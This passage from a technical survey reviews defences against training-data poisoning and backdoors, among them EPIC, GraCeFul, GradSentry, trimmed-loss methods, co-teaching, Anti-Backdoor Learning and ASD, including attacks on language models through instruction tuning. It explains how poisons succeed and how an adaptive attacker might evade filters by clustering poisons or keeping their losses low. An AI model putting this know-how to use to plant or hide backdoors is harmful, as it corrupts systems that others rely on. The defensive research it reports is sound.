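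An attacker could overcome the clipping by using more poisons. On the shopping records, such attacks succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping limit, though at the strictest limit they needed about five poisons on average instead of one. Enough noise could stop most of the attacks, but it reduced one model's accuracy by 75% and another's by 61%. The noise stays the same size throughout training while the gradients shrink, so it eventually overwhelms the signal from the clean data.

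Clipping also failed against the strong indiscriminate attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. Accuracy fell by 18% without a defence and by 22% with a strict limit on gradient size. Of the 4,320 poisons, 3,970 were the same image, and limiting each gradient does little to stop thousands of identical gradients from adding up.

### EPIC: deleting isolated gradients

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) went back to deleting examples, but chose them by where each example's gradient lies among those of its class. Their method, EPIC, defends against targeted attacks that slightly alter correctly labelled images. To change the prediction on a target image, the poisons must together push the model in the same direction as the target would if it were in the training set with the attacker's label.

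Most images can't be altered enough to do this. Yang and colleagues took 500 poisons from a gradient-matching attack and searched for the smallest group that made the attack succeed. When the network trained from scratch, only 8% of the poisons belonged to this group, which they call the effective poisons. In transfer learning, where the defender trains only the last layer of an existing network, about 90% did. The gradient that the poisons have to match has far fewer dimensions in that case, so matching it is easier.

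Effective poisons start out as different images and move towards the target's gradient along different paths. Early in training, according to Yang and colleagues, this leaves them far from the rest of their class and also far from one another. The ineffective poisons stay in larger groups. EPIC uses this as follows:

1. Train the network on all the data for a warm-up period, such as 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data).
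2. Compute a gradient for each example. To save time, EPIC uses the gradient with respect to the input of the last layer, which costs little more than computing the loss.
3. In each class, choose a number of medoids. These are real examples, picked so that the total distance from every example to its nearest medoid is as small as possible. The number of medoids is between 10% and 30% of the data.
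4. Assign every example to its nearest medoid, and delete any medoid that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Continue training on what is left for a few epochs, then return to step 2.

Suppose that gradients are single numbers and a class has six of them: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1.0, 1.1 and 5. The best three medoids are 0.1, 1.0 and 5. The first two represent other points as well, but 5 represents only itself, so EPIC deletes it.

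The table shows results on CIFAR-10. Every attack except Sleeper Agent poisoned 1% of the training images. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack whose poisoned images do not contain the trigger, and the paper gives no separate poisoning rate for it.

| Attack | Training | Attack success, before → after | Test accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | from scratch | 45% → 1% | 95.0% → 90.3% |
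| Sleeper Agent | from scratch | 79% → 12% | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer only | 86% → 1% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Feature collision | last layer only | 40% → 0% | 94.7% → 94.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | fine-tuning | 80% → 0% | 92.2% → 92.4% |

EPIC doesn't reduce accuracy when the defender starts from an existing network, but it lowers accuracy by five or six percentage points when the defender trains from scratch. Choosing fewer medoids reduces this loss, because fewer clean examples then end up alone. With medoids at 10% of the data, accuracy against gradient matching was 92.5% and the attack succeeded 2.3% of the time. With 30%, the figures were 87.1% and 0.7%. DP-SGD held the same attack to a similar success rate, 2%, but its accuracy was only 80.7%. Each deletion in EPIC shortens the remaining epochs, which limits the added training time. With 10% medoids, training took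 1 hour 50 minutes instead of 1 hour 18 minutes.

Yang and colleagues also tried deleting the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence during training, at several thresholds. Both rules removed more clean data than EPIC and failed to eliminate the effective poisons. At different times in training, an effective poison could lie well inside its own class, inside the target's class or on the border between them, and the model often classified it with complete confidence. The gradient formula would lead us to expect this, since loss and gradient length both depend on how far the model's prediction is from the label.

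The attack mostly failed in Han and colleagues' test of EPIC, even though the filter caught only 60 of 500 gradient-matching poisons. This may be because only some poisons are effective. If 8% are, EPIC could have caught most of those 40 or so while missing nearly all of the harmless ones. But Han and colleagues' counts don't show which poisons EPIC removed. EPIC also deleted 40% of the dataset, which might weaken a delicate attack no matter which images it removed. Deleting the same number of images at random and retraining would help separate the two explanations.

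EPIC has the same weakness as the k-nearest-neighbour score. If the class in the example contained a second poison at 5.1, the medoid at 5 would no longer be alone, and EPIC would keep both. Yang and colleagues accept that an attacker who knows about EPIC would try to produce clusters of effective poisons. They argue that this would be impractical, because the attacker would have to control how the gradients move throughout training, and that it might make the poisons less effective. They leave for future work the possibility of choosing starting images whose gradients end up close together. EPIC's high success rates therefore apply to attacks that were not designed to evade it.

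The paper also proves that training with EPIC reduces the loss at a similar rate to training on all the data, provided the deletions barely change the average gradient. This suggests that EPIC preserves accuracy, but it doesn't show that the attack fails, because "all the data" includes the poisons.

### Clustering the gradients of a language model

A language model predicts one token at a time, so its output-layer gradient is the classifier's formula added up over the tokens t of the text:

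∇ℓ = Σₜ (pₜ − e_yₜ) hₜᵀ

This matrix has a row for every token in the vocabulary. For Llama-2-7B it contains about 131 million numbers per training example, which is too many to store for a whole dataset.

In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) introduce GraCeFul, a filter that applies a discrete cosine transform to each of these matrices. JPEG compression uses the same operation to split an image into coarse and fine patterns. GraCeFul keeps the coarsest 1/64 of each transformed matrix, reduces it to a vector of 32 numbers, groups the examples into two clusters by the angles between their vectors, and deletes the smaller cluster. Wu and colleagues chose the transform because earlier work had found that models learn backdoors faster than normal behaviour in this frequency representation.

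GraCeFul was tested on four question-answering datasets in which 10% of the examples were poisoned. It found between 98% and 100% of the poisons on three of them and between 87% and 89% on WebQA, a set of web search questions. The attack success rate after filtering was zero in every case, even though about 40 poisons remained in WebQA. An earlier filter called CUBE, which clusters the model's internal activations instead of gradients, found every poison but deleted so many clean examples that accuracy on WebQA dropped by eight or nine percentage points. On a dataset that took about four hours to train on, GraCeFul took 40 minutes and CUBE took 114.

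Like activation clustering, GraCeFul always produces two clusters and deletes one of them, even when the data are clean. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on unpoisoned versions of the same datasets, it kept 96% of the examples in one dataset but only 52% in WebQA. It also deletes the wrong cluster when poisons make up more than half of the data, because the method relies on poisons being in the minority.

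### How far GradSentry's score can be trusted

GradSentry avoids these problems by scoring each example separately, using the normalised entropy H. If m directions are equally strong and the rest are absent, H equals log m / log 16, so H is 0.5 for four directions and 0.75 for eight.

These values show how much answer length alone could matter. If the loss counts only the answer's tokens, a three-token answer can't score above 0.40, however strange it is. The thresholds that best separated poisons from clean examples were about 0.75 on three of the four datasets, which corresponds to eight equally strong directions. The malicious phrase in these attacks is roughly a dozen tokens long, so it alone can push a short answer past that threshold. To rule out length as the explanation, Zhao and colleagues would need to test the filter on clean answers as long as the poisoned ones.

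Their test against an attacker who knows about GradSentry doesn't address this. The attacker added harmless sentences to the question and kept only the first 50% or 70% of the true answer, but every poisoned answer still ended with the whole malicious phrase. GradSentry caught all of these poisons. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could search directly for poisons with low entropy, and they limit their claim to the attack they tested.

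GradSentry chooses a threshold by drawing a smooth curve through the distribution of scores and cutting at the lowest point between the two peaks. If it can't find two peaks, because there are too few examples or no poisons, it uses 0.7. On clean data it kept more than 99% of the examples in three datasets and 89% of WebQA, far better than GraCeFul. But the best threshold varied from about 0.70 to 0.80 between language models, so one fixed value may not suit them all.

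The choice of layer matters even more. On one dataset, GradSentry achieved an F1 of 99.8% using the output layer. With layers from the middle of the network, it still caught every poison, but the best F1 among those tested was only about 19%. When 10% of the data is poisoned, a filter that deletes the entire dataset has a true positive rate of 100%, a precision of 10% and an F1 of 18.2%, so these filters had deleted almost everything. For one of these layers, the ideal threshold would have given an F1 of 95%, but the automatic rule chose a poor threshold, and a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisons can't tell when this has happened.

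GraCeFul's performance also depends on the layer. When Wu and colleagues used parameters from the first attention layer instead of the output layer, one attack still succeeded 99% of the time after filtering. Parameters from the last attention layer worked as well as the output layer. Backdoors of this kind change what the model writes, so it makes sense that their gradients are easiest to recognise close to the output.

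### Comparing gradients with known bad behaviour

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) points out that both language-model filters look for backdoors with an explicit trigger and a fixed response. Some harmful training data has neither. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code can start giving malicious advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

Reddy and colleagues look for such data by scoring each training example on how closely its gradient matches the direction of the gradients from collected examples of the harmful behaviour. They tested this on 6,000 insecure pieces of code and 6,000 similar but secure ones, using models that had already become harmful after training on the insecure code. The AUC was 86.5% for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. Both scores are better than chance, but the Qwen score is too low to filter individual examples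 with any confidence.

Computing the score takes little enough compute to be practical for large datasets. Reddy and colleagues compute gradients only for the last four blocks of a small model and compress each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. This let them process 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight Nvidia H100 processors. They removed the 20% that agreed most with a collection of unsafe responses and trained a Qwen model on the rest. The success rate of a standard jailbreak fell from 47.7% to 37% (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model ignore its safety training). When a language model chose the 20% to remove by reading the examples, the rate was 47.3%.

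This experiment shows that a defender can use gradients to find harmful examples that look innocent, but it does not show that the method works against an attacker, because nobody had deliberately poisoned Tulu 3. The defender also has to supply examples of the behaviour to look for, which is possible for a general problem such as unsafe answers but much harder for a backdoor whose response only the attacker knows.

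## Removing high-loss points

An example's loss, like the length of its gradient, reflects how badly the model fits it, but the loss takes far less computation. Dirty-label poisons should have high losses, because their labels contradict the pattern in the clean data. A simple loss filter, like the one in Koh and colleagues' tests, therefore deletes the points with the highest loss. But a model trained on poisoned data has already partly fit the poisons, which lowers their losses and raises those of some clean points. Trimmed-loss methods try to correct this by refitting the model to the points with the lowest loss and then scoring every point again.

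### The trimmed loss

Ordinary training minimises the total loss over all n points. The trimmed loss counts only a fraction α of them, and the defender minimises it over the choice of points as well as the parameters:

(θ̂, Ŝ) = argmin over θ and S, with |S| = αn, of Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) for i in S

With 50,000 points and α = 0.95, the solution is the set of 47,500 points that a single model can fit best, together with that model. The formula doesn't distinguish poisoned points from clean ones, so the defender has to assume that a model can fit the clean points better than any equally large set that includes poisons.

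Trying every subset is hopeless. Ten points have 210 subsets of six, and 100 points have more than 10²⁸ subsets of 60. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, alternate between two easier problems instead. Their method, ITLM, works as follows:

1. Train a model on all the points.
2. Compute the loss of every point, including any dropped earlier, and keep the αn points with the lowest losses.
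3. Retrain on the points kept, and return to step 2.

Step 2 selects the points with the lowest loss under the current model, and step 3 fits the model to those points. If training always finds the minimum, neither step can raise the trimmed loss, so the procedure eventually settles, though possibly on a poor solution.

### Two sets of ten points

Estimating a mean is the simplest case. The model is a single number θ, and the loss of a point y is (y − θ)². Suppose four of ten points are poisoned, all with the value 12, and the defender knows there are four and keeps six points.

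First, let the clean points be 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The mean of all ten points is 7.8. Each poison has a loss of 17.6, and the highest loss among the clean points is 14.4, for the point at 4. Trimming removes all four poisons, and the new estimate is 5, the mean of the clean points. The poisons' losses then rise to 49, so another round changes nothing.

Now let the clean points be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Their mean is still 5, the overall mean is still 7.8 and each poison still has a loss of 17.6. But the clean points at 0 and 2 have losses of 60.8 and 33.6, so the filter removes them first.

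| Round | Estimate before | Points kept | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 12 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 6, 8, 10, 12, 12, 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 8, 10, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 8, 10, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 11 |

The procedure ends up keeping every poisoned point and dropping four clean ones. Its estimate of 11 is much worse than the 7.8 the defender would have got without removing any points.

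A better starting point would not reliably fix this. If the procedure started at 5, it would keep the six clean points and stay there, but that solution has a trimmed loss of 70, compared with 14 for the solution at 11. A defender who tried several starting points and kept the best fit would choose 11, and so would one who checked all 210 subsets. In the first example, by contrast, the clean set has a trimmed loss of 2, and every set that includes a poison has a loss of at least 39.

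The two examples differ only in the spread of the clean points. A single estimate can fit four identical poisons perfectly, so trimming can keep them and remove spread-out clean points, even when the clean points are in the majority. Uncoordinated errors are much easier to trim. If the four bad points were at −20, −10, 20 and 30, the overall mean would be 5 and the first round would remove all four, although most of them are much further from the clean data than 12 is.

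Few attacks poison 40% of a dataset, but poisons can easily make up 40% of a rare kind of example, as in the subpopulation attacks that sometimes led SEVER to delete clean data.

### What theory guarantees

Shen and Sanghavi proved that ITLM works for generalised linear models, in which the label is a known function ω of a weighted sum of features, plus noise:

y = ω(φ(x) · θ*) + e

Here φ(x) is the vector of features, θ* holds the true parameters and σ measures the size of the noise e. In the linear case, with a large enough sample, the result for arbitrarily corrupted labels simplifies to

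‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ ½ ‖θₜ − θ*‖ + Cσ

for some constant C. Without noise, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, so three rounds reduce a distance of 8 to 1 or less. With noise, the guarantee stops improving at a distance of about 2Cσ.

The noise σ corresponds to the spread of the clean points in the examples. The second estimate was off from the true mean by 6, which is 1.8 times the clean points' standard deviation of 3.4. Collecting more data doesn't remove this kind of error. In Shen and Sanghavi's simulations with 100 features and a lot of noise, the error stopped falling as the sample grew.

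The theorem assumes that the attacker corrupts labels but not inputs, that the share of clean points is above some threshold, and that the defender keeps fewer points than are clean. The inputs must also be varied enough for any large subset of them to determine all the parameters.

Awasthi, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models*, later proved a much tighter bound for a version of the same procedure. For linear regression with normally distributed noise, the error is at most a constant times σε log(1/ε), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and ε is the share of corrupted labels. If 1% of labels are corrupted, this is a constant times about 0.05σ. The bound shrinks as the poisons become rarer, and no method could achieve a much smaller error.

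This result also assumes that the inputs are intact. An attacker who can choose inputs can place a point so far from the rest that the fitted line tilts towards it, and the point then has a small loss. To handle such attacks, Awasthi and colleagues first remove abnormal inputs with a separate filter, but their guarantee then requires the defender to know the covariance of the clean inputs.

### Wrong labels and a backdoor in CIFAR-10

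These theorems don't cover training a whole neural network. For networks, ITLM relies on experiments in which Shen and Sanghavi trained on data with wrong labels or backdoor poisons. The networks classified clean examples correctly more often than bad ones, especially in the first epochs, but could later fit both. On CIFAR-10, Shen and Sanghavi therefore stopped training early in the first four rounds and trained fully in later rounds. They also restarted the network from random parameters in each round.

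The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two kinds of labelling error. Random errors replace a label with any other, while systematic errors give all the mislabelled examples of a class the same wrong label.

| Errors | Share of labels wrong | No filter | ITLM | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 40% | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| Systematic | 30% | 73.5% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
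| Random | 30% | 73.6% | 88.2% | 90.7% |
| Systematic | 10% | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Random | 10% | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

ITLM recovered most of the lost accuracy. It did slightly worse on systematic errors, which agree with one another as coordinated poisons do.

In a test on a small sample of MNIST, where 40% of the labels were systematically wrong, much of ITLM's benefit came from repeating it. Accuracy was 66.7% without a filter, 70.3% after filtering by distance from the class centre, 74.3% after one round of ITLM and 85.0% after five.

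In all these tests, the researchers set α five percentage points below the true share of clean examples, which a real defender would have to estimate. A bad estimate can make filtering worse than not filtering. When 70% of the MNIST labels were randomly wrong, setting α 15 points too low reduced accuracy to 68.0%, compared with 80.9% without a filter.

Shen and Sanghavi also tested ITLM on a backdoor. They added a small X or L watermark to 250 images of one class and labeled them as another class. Across the four pairs of classes they tested, the attack succeeded 96.3% to 98.1% of the time without a defense and 0.1% to 1.3% of the time with ITLM. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by at most about half a percentage point. ITLM dropped 2% of the data, or about 1,000 images, so at least three-quarters of those were clean.

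The defense worked poorly without early stopping. It depends on measuring the loss before the network has learned the trigger, and networks learn some backdoors faster than the clean data, which leaves little time for the measurement.

### TRIM and the unknown number of poisons

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, used the same alternation to protect linear regression. Their algorithm, TRIM, starts with a random subset of the data, fits a model to it, keeps the points with the smallest losses and repeats until the loss stops falling. The defender has to specify how many points to keep.

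One test used a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous in the wrong amount. With a poisoning rate of 20%, the strongest attack changed the predicted dose by at least 139% for half of the patients. Older methods for handling outliers gave little protection because the poisoned points resembled clean data. On a house-price dataset, for example, Huber regression, which gives less weight to large errors, more than tripled the model's error compared with using no defense.

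TRIM kept the mean squared error within about 1% of the unpoisoned model's on all three datasets. It was also the fastest defense, taking 0.02 seconds on the house price dataset. But Jagielski and colleagues gave TRIM the exact number of poisoned points.

They also proved a guarantee that needs no assumptions about how the data are distributed. Suppose there are n clean points and r poisons for each clean one, with r below 1. If TRIM keeps n points, at least (1 − r)n of them are clean. In ordinary linear regression, the best possible choice of points and model has a total loss no higher than the clean model's total loss on the clean data, because keeping exactly the clean points was one of the options. The average loss on the clean points kept is therefore at most

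1/(1 − r)

times the clean model's average loss. With 20 poisons per 100 clean points, the factor is 1.25.

The guarantee applies to the best possible solution, which TRIM may not find. It also covers only the clean points that TRIM keeps. In the second ten-point example, r is 2/3 and the clean model's average loss is 11.7, so the theorem allows an average loss of 35 on the clean points kept. Those points, 8 and 10, have an average loss of only 5 at the estimate of 11, while the four clean points that TRIM dropped have an average loss of 69. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the points kept will represent the rest when r is small, which is reasonable unless the attacker targets a small group.

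Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) object in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* that TRIM could take exponential time in the worst case. The only proven limit on its number of rounds is the number of possible subsets, though in practice it needed a few dozen rounds at most. Their alternative, Proda, samples random groups of points and looks for the groups with the lowest error. They argue that any poisons in such a group must follow the pattern of the clean data and do little damage. That seems too optimistic, since a group made up of three of the poisons at 12 would have no error.

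Not knowing the number of poisons is a more practical problem. Müller and colleagues showed that TRIM works well only if the assumed poisoning rate is about right. Their version, iTrim, runs TRIM with several assumed rates and compares the training losses. On the warfarin data with 4% poison, the training loss fell by several orders of magnitude as the assumed rate rose to 4%, and then barely changed. iTrim chooses the first rate beyond which the loss no longer falls by much.

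In tests on 26 datasets with seven kinds of regression model, including neural networks, iTrim consistently did better than TRIM with an assumed poisoning rate of 14%. In the warfarin test, 2% poison raised the median error across the models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim brought it back to 8.51.

The kink was easy to find because the attack moved each poison's target value to the opposite end of its range, which gave the poisons very large losses. Stealthier poisons, such as those of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, stay close to the clean model's predictions, so they might not produce a visible kink.

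### Small-loss selection

Researchers who study accidental labelling errors use the loss within a single training run. In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) train two networks at once. From every batch of examples, each network selects those with the smallest losses and passes them to the other network, which trains only on that selection. The share selected in epoch T is

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

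where τ is the share of wrong labels. If 45% of the labels are wrong and a batch has 128 examples, each network selects about 99 of them in epoch 5 and 70 from epoch 10 onwards. The share is high at first because networks learn the clean examples first, and it falls before they begin to memorise the wrong labels.

Using two networks is meant to stop mistakes from reinforcing themselves. If a network selects a mislabelled example for its own training, the example's loss falls and the network becomes more likely to select it again. The estimate in the second ten-point example drifted from 7.8 to 11 in much the same way. Two networks with different starting parameters make somewhat different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's.

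On MNIST with 45% of the labels changed to one particular wrong class, ordinary training reached 56.5% accuracy, small-loss selection without the exchange reached 80.9%, and co-teaching reached 87.6%. With 20% of the labels randomly wrong, co-teaching reached 97.3%, but a method that estimates which classes get confused with which reached 98.8%.

Co-teaching never deletes an example permanently, so a poison left out in one epoch can return in the next. That matters little for accidental errors, but it could let the model learn a backdoor. The experiments didn't include an attacker. Both networks would probably select poisons that are easy for any network to fit, and nothing in the method would make them reject correctly labelled poisons.

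### Language models

Instruction tuning trains a language model on many written tasks with example answers, often collected from the public. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) added 100 dirty-label poisons to a set of roughly 5,000 examples, most of them about judging the tone of a text. The poisons were negative texts that mentioned James Bond and were labeled positive. After training, a model with 3 billion parameters misjudged 92.8% of the negative texts that mentioned Bond, even in tasks it had not been trained on.

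Wan and colleagues then ranked the training examples by loss and deleted those with the highest loss first. The amount of data they had to delete to remove half of the poisons depended heavily on when they measured the loss.

| Model used to measure the loss | Share of data deleted to remove half of the poisons |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After 2 epochs | 6.3% |
| After 6 epochs | 53.2% |

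After two epochs of training, the filter had to delete about 315 examples to catch 50 poisons, a precision of about 16%. After six epochs, it did slightly worse than deleting examples at random, because the model had learned the poisons too. A defender who can't tell which examples are poisons has no direct way to find the best time to filter.

Deleting the 6.3% of training examples with the highest loss and retraining reduced the attack's success rate to 35.2% and accuracy on ordinary examples by 3.0%. Stopping training after two epochs, without deleting anything, reduced the success rate more, to 21.4%, but lowered accuracy by 4.5%. The test also favoured the filter, because Wan and colleagues had selected poisons that a similar model scored as strongly negative, and these were likely to have high losses when labelled positive.

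*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) reports that the same filter failed on Llama-7B with 10,000 training examples, 1% of which were poisons that taught the model to refuse certain requests. Deleting the half of the data with the highest losses removed only 48% of the poisons, about as many as random deletion would have. The paper suggests that the model found refusals easy to learn because its safety training had already taught it to refuse. But the researchers trained for six epochs, by which point the filter had already failed for Wan and colleagues, so their result doesn't show how many poisons an earlier measurement would have caught.

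In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the loss after two epochs and got an even worse result. They tested two filters on dirty-label poisons in three datasets: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), tweets labelled by sentiment (TweetEval) and harmless questions that models tend to refuse (FalseReject). One filter used the fine-tuned model's loss on the answer. The other used the input's perplexity under the language model GPT-2, which is high when the model predicts the text poorly. Both treated high scores as suspicious. An AUC below 50% means poisons tended to score lower than clean examples.

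| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisons | AUC, perplexity | Poisons caught by perplexity | AUC, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.7 | 20.7 | 41.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| TweetEval | 233.1 | 59.0 | 9.8% | 0% | 0.0% |
| FalseReject | 92.4 | 34.8 | 8.4% | 0% | 0.0% |

The share of poisons caught is measured at a false positive rate of at most 5%. Random deletion at that rate would have caught about 5% of the poisons, so the perplexity filter did worse than chance on all three datasets. A perplexity filter can catch garbled text or rare tokens, but the trigger in TweetEval and FalseReject was an ordinary topic, so the wording was not unusual. The loss filter did worse still. On those two datasets, nearly every poison had a lower loss than nearly every clean example.

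After two epochs, Wan and colleagues' model had not learned their attack well, so many of the poisons still had high losses. The low losses in the newer test suggest that its models had already learned the poisoned answers by then. The number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to when a defender should measure the loss.

Wu, Hong and colleagues note that a filter for unusually low scores might have caught their poisons. Deleting the 5% of examples with the lowest losses after two epochs of training would have left at least half of the poisons in Wan and colleagues' data.

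## Removing points that are learned too fast

A trigger that always appears with the same label is easy to learn, so a model can fit backdoor poisons before it fits most clean examples. Some defenses therefore look for poisons among the examples with the lowest losses early in training. Trimmed-loss methods keep those same examples, yet both approaches have stopped real attacks in experiments.

### Why a trigger is a shortcut

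To recognise a dog, a network has to combine many features that change with breed, pose and background. If 5,000 training images have the same patch in one corner and the label "dog", the patch alone predicts the label. The network can therefore learn the patch much sooner than it learns to recognise dogs.

A simple linear model shows what determines the speed. Suppose the trigger adds one feature of size a to each poison, and w is the weight that connects this feature to the target label. The rest of the image counts against that label by an amount c, because it still looks like a horse or a ship. The score for the target label is then

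z = aw − c

and the predicted probability is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With a poisoning rate ρ and a learning rate η, each training step raises z on average by

η a² ρ (1 − p)

With a = 1, c = 3, η = 0.1 and 500 steps per epoch, if 10% of the data is poisoned, the model needs about 400 steps, less than one epoch, to assign the target label a probability above 50%. If 0.1% is poisoned, it needs about 80 epochs. Doubling the size of the trigger makes learning four times as fast. Training a real network also adjusts the layers that detect the trigger, so these times are only illustrative.

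*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect in a real network by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and recording the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. In every case the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster during the first few epochs, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two.

The network was slower to learn SIG, which adds faint wavy stripes to correctly labelled images, and two attacks that optimise their poisons in a network's feature space. Feature collision, one of these two, was also the weakest attack, with a success rate of 88.5%, while all the others exceeded 99%.

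Li and colleagues argue that fast learning is a basic weakness of backdoors, because a trigger that is hard to learn makes the attack weaker or requires more poisons. But an attacker only needs the model to learn the trigger by the end of training, which can last 100 epochs. Tests with 5,000 poisons are also weak evidence about attacks with 50.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

The gap between poisons and clean images doesn't last, because the network soon fits the clean images too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) tries to preserve the gap by changing the training loss. For an example with ordinary loss ℓ, the new loss is

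sign(ℓ − γ) × ℓ

with γ = 0.5. While ℓ is above 0.5, training reduces it as usual. When ℓ falls below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean examples therefore hover around a loss of 0.5, which means that the model gives their labels a probability of about 61%.

The losses of poisoned examples fall so quickly that the reversed training doesn't bring them back up to the threshold. The last-layer gradient helps explain why. In a two-class model, this gradient is about 40 times smaller at a loss of 0.01 than at 0.5, so an example whose loss drops well below the threshold gets only a small push upwards.

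The whole procedure takes 100 epochs:

1. Train with the modified loss for 20 epochs.
2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss.
3. Train normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, minimise the average loss on the other examples minus the average loss on the isolated ones.

The last step is called unlearning, since it makes the model worse at predicting the attacker's label for the isolated poisons. A small sample can be enough because all the poisons share one target class. If the model learns from 500 poisoned images that the trigger doesn't mean "dog", this can carry over to the other 4,500.

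Li and colleagues tested the modified loss against BadNets, an attack that stamps a small patch on mislabelled images, and isolated 1% of the data after 20 epochs. With ordinary training, poisons made up 26% of the isolated images on CIFAR-10, 89% on traffic signs and 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. The modified loss raised all three figures to 100%.

Against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%. On the other two datasets, the average rates after ABL were 7.3% and 6.0%. ABL was weaker against some attacks. On CIFAR-10, Blend, which lays a faint pattern over the whole image, still succeeded 16% of the time. Dynamic, which gives each image its own trigger, succeeded 18% of the time, and an attack that combines features of existing classes succeeded 30% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to defend against because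 clean photographs can contain similar patterns.

They also report that ABL models are about as accurate as models trained on clean data, which somewhat overstates the CIFAR-10 results. ABL models averaged 84.8% accuracy there under attack, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary model trained on clean images. Running ABL on clean data lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, so most of the gap appeared only when the training data was poisoned.

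### Why deleting the fastest points can fail

Li and colleagues give two reasons why the simpler approach of deleting low-loss examples after a few epochs and retraining is ineffective. First, some poisons can have high losses even when the average loss of the poisons is low, and strong attacks such as Trojan and Dynamic can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons. Second, if the defender waits longer, many clean examples also reach a low loss, so the filter deletes them as well.

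Their experiments show how much the number of deletions matters. The dataset contained 5,000 BadNets poisons.

| What the defender did | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 85.4% |
| Deleted the lowest-loss 1% and retrained | 100% | 85.2% |
| Deleted the lowest-loss 20% and retrained | 11.2% | 86.0% |
| Isolated 1% and unlearned it | 3.0% | 86.1% |

Deleting 1% of the images could remove at most 500 poisoned images, so at least 4,500 remained. Deleting 20% worked fairly well, even though at least half of the deleted images were clean. Deletion remains an option, but these results show that it requires the defender to find nearly all the poisoned images, whereas unlearning needs only a pure sample of them.

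If the isolated examples are clean, unlearning them teaches the model to misclassify real images, whereas deleting them only loses 1% of the data. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, attribute ABL's poor accuracy against two attacks to this problem. On CIFAR-10, ABL reduced accuracy from 93.6% to 84.1% against WaNet, which slightly warps each image, and from 93.8% to 82.7% against Refool, which adds a fake reflection.

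*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested ABL against a correctly labelled attack on CIFAR-10. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, all 500 images that ABL isolated were poisons. When 5% was poisoned, none of the 500 were, although a random sample of that size would have contained about 25. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up exactly 10% of the training set, so at the higher rate every image of the target class carried the trigger. At the lower rate only half of them did, so the trigger alone no longer identified every image in the class.

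### Adaptive splitting

ASD, a method by Gao and colleagues, updates the suspicious set throughout training instead of fixing it once. It divides the data into a clean pool, whose labels the model uses, and a polluted pool, whose labels it ignores. The model still learns from the images in the polluted pool through semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together. Putting a clean image in the polluted pool therefore does less harm than deleting it would.

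ASD's clean pool starts with ten verified images per class. During the first 60 epochs, ASD gradually adds the images in each class with the lowest losses under the current model. For the next 30 epochs, the pool contains the half of the whole dataset with the lowest losses. A low loss suggests a clean image here, the opposite of ABL's rule, because the model learned from verified images first and has trained on few of the attacker's labels.

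At this point the model still gives high losses to both the poisons and some clean images that are hard to classify. ASD separates the two with a step called meta-split. It copies the model, trains the copy for one epoch on the entire dataset with all its labels, and measures how far each example's loss falls. A BadNets poison's loss falls almost to zero, while the loss on a hard clean image falls much less. Suppose a poison and an odd photograph of a dog both have a loss of 6 before the extra epoch. If the poison's loss drops to 0.1 and the photograph's drops to 4, the falls are 5.9 and 2. ASD puts the examples with the smallest falls into the clean pool and discards the copy.

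Against six attacks on CIFAR-10, ASD reduced their average success rate from 99.4% to 1.1%, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.3%. In a separate test without meta-split, accuracy was only about 80%. ASD took about three times as long as ABL.

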